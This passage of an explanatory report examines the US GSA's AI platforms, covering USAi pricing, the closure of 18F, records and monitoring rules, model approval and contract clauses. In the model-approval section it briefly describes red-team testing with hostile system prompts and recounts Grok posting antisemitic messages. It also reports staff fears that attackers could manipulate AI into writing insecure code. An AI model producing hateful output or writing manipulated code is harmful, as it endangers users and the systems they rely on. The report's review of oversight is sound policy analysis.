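| USAi | Platform fee plus usage costs | No end date given |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
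| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

These deals make USAi harder to sell. OpenAI's deal has no platform fee and no minimum order, so an agency that has already chosen ChatGPT can buy it directly and pay only for what it uses. The case for paying USAi's fee rests on what a single vendor doesn't provide, such as a choice of models and a neutral way to compare them.

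In October, Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, made the case for paying for USAi. He said it spares agencies months of security approvals and lengthy trials, during which the technology may change. GSA does "most of the boring work", he said, so that agencies don't each have to solve the same problems. He did not directly address the new charges, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). The argument is strongest for small agencies, which have few people to do that work.

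Agencies that pay by the token no longer need to buy a licence for everyone, which helps if their staff use AI as unevenly as GSA's did in 2025. But their bills are harder to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

GSA says OneGov's negotiated discounts have saved about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI deals. If GSA counts the full discount from the normal price, the total includes discounts on products that agencies would not have bought at that price, so the cash saving is smaller.

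USAi now has to cover its costs from what other agencies are willing to pay, much the same requirement that 18F failed to meet. Whitman said in May that the price would depend partly on "how big our team needs to be", according to MeriTalk. He also described the return on giving everyone a chatbot as an "unknown quantity", which makes it difficult for GSA to set a fee or for an agency to judge whether it is worth paying.

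### New leaders at TTS

GSA's AI plans continued after Barbaccia succeeded Shedd as director in February 2026. Two months later, GSA said it intended to charge for USAi, and it posted the charge on its website about a week after Corcos took over from Barbaccia. The timing suggests that Corcos inherited the pricing decision, and neither change of director seems to have altered the basic plan for the platform.

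Besides his role at TTS, Corcos is acting deputy commissioner of GSA's purchasing arm and acting head of Login.gov. Will reported that Corcos had sought access to government data while at the Treasury. That makes his view of Shedd's Login.gov proposal important, but he doesn't appear to have stated one publicly.

There have been changes below him too. In August, GSA decided to reinstate the director of FedRAMP (Robles, 2026, *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles*). In September, an AI engineer from the Treasury replaced the head of the U.S. Web Design System, which helps agencies build accessible, mobile-friendly websites (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s web design system head replaced with Treasury AI engineer*).

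Staffing may affect USAi more than any of these appointments. Whitman wanted a "staffed program office" to support the paid service. GSA has not said whether the people who run USAi are among the TTS employees facing possible reassignment.

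## Did AI stand in for 18F's expertise, and who oversees the tools?

There is little evidence that GSA meant AI to do 18F's work. GSAi did different jobs, and Thomas Shedd gave other reasons for closing the team. But officials expected AI to make up for staff losses across the government. The closure also removed people who could have helped agencies choose and check AI systems. GSA itself is now responsible for most of that checking.

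### What the critics said

The accusation that AI replaced 18F combines several complaints from different people. One came from an anonymous AI expert, who asked in *WIRED* in March 2025 whether giving everyone AI was a way to legitimise more job cuts. Ehikian, then GSA's acting administrator, said AI was "not about eliminating workers". His staff had reason to be sceptical. Fast Feed's *We Don’t Want an AI Demo, We Want Answers*, a summary of *WIRED*'s reporting, describes how employees at his first all-staff meeting hoped to hear why GSA was cutting jobs, but he demonstrated GSAi instead.

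Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, was blunter than Ehikian. In August 2025, after more than 148,000 civil servants had left, he said the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for the losses, according to Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025). His statement and Ehikian's can both be true, since a government can cut staff for other reasons and then use AI to cope. But Shedd had already connected staff cuts with AI in his February 2025 meeting. In the recording 404 Media obtained, he said a smaller workforce would still have "a ton of programs" to run, and called this a "huge opportunity" for automation.

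Another complaint was that AI would make mistakes in sensitive work. A GSA employee told 404 Media that AI-written code could contain security holes, either by accident or because an attacker had manipulated the AI into writing them. The employee also disliked the idea of training AI on federal contracts, because Musk's companies hold billions of dollars' worth of them. 404 Media later reported that other staff worried an AI analysing contracts might recommend cancelling critical ones. These risks are real, but GSA does not seem to have released the coding agents Shedd promised, so there is no record of how they performed.

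Former 18F staff and their allies complained about lost expertise. In *Learning From the Legacy of 18F*, Eaves and Hartley (2025) argue that a government can't buy technology well without people who understand what it is buying, and that being able to build software in-house gives an agency leverage over its suppliers. Hartley co-founded 18F, so she is not neutral, but she and Eaves also concede that some of the team's projects failed and that having to sell its services sometimes kept the team from working on the most important problems. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, likewise argues in *Agency Breakdown General Services Administration* (2026) that the government lost its in-house experts when 18F closed.

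Few of these critics linked 18F to the AI plans. Eaves and Hartley do not mention GSA's AI tools. In their appeal, the dismissed staff attribute their removal to politics and to their objections to giving DOGE access to GSA's systems. The employee who warned about AI-written code did say that 18F was being gutted, but expected the administration to poach its best coders and let the rest "wither away" rather than replace them with software.

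Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher who had worked in the Biden administration, came closest to making the full accusation. He told Government Executive that firing people with expertise and then using AI to replace their knowledge doesn't work, though he was talking about the government as a whole.

### Could the tools do 18F's job?

The table compares some of 18F's main tasks with what GSA's AI tools offered.

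| Task | 18F | GSA's AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Buying software | Worked out what an agency needed and helped it write the request for bids | Draft the wording once somebody supplies the requirements |
| Building software | Designed, built and tested working services such as Direct File | Suggest code for a programmer to check and install |
| Giving advice | Ran workshops and worked alongside agency staff | Answer questions and summarise guidance |
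| Finding shared needs | Turned problems that several agencies had into common products, such as Cloud.gov | Do not do this, although USAi is itself a common product |

GSA's AI tools overlap with 18F's work in drafting and writing code. The overlap may be growing, because GSA's September 2025 AI strategy, by Whitman, includes software to draft "acquisition strategies" and assistants that carry out series of tasks for contracting officers. Advice on how to buy was one of 18F's specialities. But in March 2025 GSAi could not open a document, so it could not have replaced a team that spent months working with an agency.

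The timing is also evidence against the idea that GSA simply replaced 18F with AI. 10x began work on the chatbot in 2024, when 18F was still taking on projects, and no report credits 18F with building it. TTS and GSA's IT office launched USAi after the cuts. To GSA's credit, this shows that the agency could still deliver a large shared product without 18F.

Shedd's own plan also depended on technologists. He told TTS staff, who then included 18F, that they were "key and critical to this next phase" and that demand for technical services would "go through the roof". If the plan was to replace anyone's labour with automation, it was that of other federal workers, and TTS would build the automation. Closing 18F four weeks later made that plan harder to carry out.

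GSA soon wanted some of 18F's skills again. According to Whitman's strategy, GSA was hiring more data scientists, cybersecurity specialists and "human-centered designers", who base a service on what its users need. Such design was central to 18F. The hiring suggests that GSA still needed people with these skills, though it doesn't prove that the agency regretted the closure, because the new jobs had a different focus.

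The best evidence that staff cuts can hold back AI comes from another agency, the IRS. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that cuts had weakened the IRS's ability to manage the AI it already used. The IRS's procurement office, which handles AI contracts, lost 40% of its staff, and its chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half of the team left, according to The Washington Times (2026).

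Barbaccia was less certain about the cuts by January 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside the federal CIO’s culture-first approach* (2026) reports that when asked whether losing so many technology workers had been a mistake, he said "It remains to be seen" and noted that the government had had no major system disruptions. But outages are a poor test of what 18F did, because an agency that buys the wrong software may not notice for years.

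### Are chats federal records?

In 2025 GSA said it logged GSAi conversations but did not treat them as federal records. This matters because an agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule the National Archives has approved.

Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued in August, whether an AI chat is a record depends on what happens to the text afterwards. A chat is probably a record if an employee saves the answer in an agency system and uses it for official business, but probably not if she was only exploring a topic and never uses the answer. GSA was therefore right that many chats are not records, but a blanket rule that none of them are would go too far.

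GSA seems to have changed its approach by then. In a June privacy assessment of its own use of USAi, GSA (2026) said it keeps raw prompts and answers for 30 days, then deletes them or removes sensitive details. It follows a National Archives schedule for short-lived records. Agencies don't need a schedule to delete material that isn't a record, so GSA now appears to be treating the logs as records, at least as a precaution.

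Thirty days may be too short a time to keep some chats. Suppose a contracting officer asks the chatbot to compare two bids and relies on the comparison to choose the winner. The National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they relied on AI material in a decision, so she may have to keep the exchange for much longer. If she doesn't save it in the contract file, the log will be gone when the losing bidder asks how she decided.

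Other agencies that use USAi are responsible for their own records. Their administrators can see the logs for a limited time before USAi deletes them automatically, according to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*.

### Can managers use the system to monitor staff?

USAi gives an agency the technical means to monitor how its employees use AI. Its console shows usage figures, and the system logs what each employee types and the answers they receive.

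GSA's assessment of USAi lists reports that administrators can produce on individual employees, including how often they use the system, what feedback they give and what their use costs. Employees cannot opt out of the logging. GSA says USAi is "not deployed as an employee surveillance tool" and limits the reports to security, support and "administrative purposes". It does not define "administrative purposes", which could cover a good deal of ordinary management.

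GSA restricts who can see conversations and logs. Technical support staff can see some conversations to fix a problem, and security staff can see audit logs. The assessment does not give line managers access to their employees' chats. At any other agency, the protection depends on that agency's rules, because the GSA policy lets each agency use its logs for its "own purposes".

The National Archives' guidance includes an example of such monitoring, in which a security office suspects an employee of misusing resources, saves the log of that person's AI use and investigates. The log then becomes a federal record. The guidance covers only record-keeping, not when such an investigation is justified.

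The Privacy Act normally requires an agency to publish a notice about a system if it looks up personal information by name or another identifier. GSA says no notice is necessary because it does not "regularly" retrieve information that way. That may be accurate, but because GSA can report on individual users, it is important that this remains true.

GSA's trial policy says the companies that make the AI models cannot see prompts, answers or uploaded files. The privacy assessment lists "AI service providers" as receiving prompts and answers, but this probably means the cloud companies that run the models. Their contracts forbid them to train models on government data.

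### Who approves the models?

GSA approves models in "families" of related versions from the same company. Whitman described the process to FedScoop in August 2025 (*Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*). An AI safety team first tests a model without a system prompt to see how it behaves by default. It then adds a normal system prompt, and finally a hostile one designed to provoke bad behaviour. A safety board considers the results.

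The hardest case was xAI's Grok, which posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X, Musk's social network, in July 2025. GSA had been preparing a purchasing deal with xAI, but it fell through. House Democrats wrote to GSA asking about security and benefits to Musk's businesses.

GSA's leaders then told staff that the White House wanted Grok back in the agency's main purchasing catalogue, according to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, which summarises *WIRED*'s reporting. A reseller was soon selling Grok 3 and Grok 4 there.

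In September GSA announced the 42-cent deal for Grok 4. An official told FedScoop that the safety team had tried to reproduce the earlier behaviour, tested for bias and looked for the cause (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*). The team gave its results to the office of GSA's chief data officer, which decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines.

GSA still kept Grok off USAi while it continued internal safety tests, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok on flagship AI*. xAI's models were on the platform by April 2026. The delay suggests the tests had some effect on GSA's decisions. It also meant agencies could buy Grok before GSA was ready to offer it on USAi.

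White House pressure makes it more important to publish the safety team's findings, though it does not prove that the team changed them. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI Undermines Its Own* called for the release of the tests behind GSA's decision. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that the government should suspend Grok pending a full review. GSA does not seem to have published the test results, so outsiders have to take its word that Grok passed.

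The review structure also gives one official several roles. As chief AI officer and chief data officer, Whitman promotes AI at GSA and heads the office that cleared Grok. He also chairs the AI Oversight Committee, which reviews proposed uses of AI, and co-chairs the board above it. (Another version of GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* has "AI Safety Team" instead of "AI Oversight Committee", so the two may be the same body.) This arrangement is efficient, and other senior officials sit on both bodies, but the review is not independent.

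### What federal policy requires

The main rules are in Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Agencies covered by the memo must appoint a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of their AI uses. Large agencies such as GSA also need a governance board.

The strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment, which somebody outside the development team must review. It then has to:

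- monitor the system and train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight
- let people affected by its decisions seek a human review or appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

If a system can't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it. Small, short pilots can be exempt, and a chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical work. GSA had granted no waivers when it published its plan in September 2025.

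GSA treats its chatbot as a low-risk tool and Login.gov's face-matching system as high-impact. The low-risk label is reasonable for drafting emails, but the memo classifies AI by how people use it. If a manager asked the chatbot to rank job applicants and relied mainly on its ranking, that use would probably be high-impact, even if the manager made the final choice. GSA's rules restrict the chatbot's use for high-stakes decisions, so the safeguard depends partly on employees recognising which decisions are high-stakes.

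The memo also strengthens the complaint about lost expertise. OMB issued it a month after 18F closed and "strongly encouraged" agencies to recruit and keep technical talent in AI roles. The memo includes software engineers, product managers and customer experience specialists among the people whose work supports AI. Agencies need these skills to run the tests and write the assessments.

### What the new contract clause adds

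In autumn 2026 GSA gave federal buyers new powers over AI companies through a standard contract clause. The clause took effect on 19 October, although contracting officers could use it earlier (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor only uses AI internally.

The government can run automated tests on a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It can also suspend the model at any time. A June draft would have allowed suspension only until the company fixed its performance problems. The company must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the model significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate.

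The notice requirement addresses a weakness in testing before purchase. AI companies often update their models, so a model that passed GSA's tests in September might behave differently by December. The company should tell an agency about a serious decline even if the agency has not noticed it. But the company has to recognise the decline and judge it serious enough to report, so agencies still need to run their own tests.

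GSA also softened the clause after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. The revised version drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model's answers to factual questions are accurate and indicate any uncertainty. Contracting officers can decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so it may not cover every AI product that agencies already use.

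### Who checks GSA?

Outside reviewers have paid more attention to GSA's purchasing than to how well its AI tools work. MeriTalk reported that, for fiscal 2026, the agency's inspector general planned to examine whether GSA calculates its OneGov savings accurately. The ten most recent items in the inspector general's *Audit Reports*, which run to 10 November 2026, do not mention GSAi or USAi in their titles.

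In one of those audits, the inspector general reported in October that GSA had improperly exposed controlled unclassified information in its Google Drive. GSA told staff in 2025 to keep the same category of information out of GSAi, though the exposure did not involve the chatbot.

A GAO report used USAi as an example of lessons learned in buying AI, according to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*. That is encouraging for GSA, but a review of purchasing doesn't show agencies whether the chatbot gives correct answers.

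The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general has examined chatbots more directly. Its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* looked at how the department uses them in patient care and made three recommendations. Patient care carries greater risks than GSA's office work, but a similar review could test GSAi's answers and check whether staff follow the rules.

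Congress has overseen the tools mostly by asking questions. In a letter published in July 2025, lawmakers asked GSA and DOGE whether AI.gov, the early version of USAi, would replace any federal employees (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025). They also asked whether developers were using AI to write the platform's code, and how GSA would avoid becoming dependent on companies that offered free trials. They gave the agencies six days to answer.
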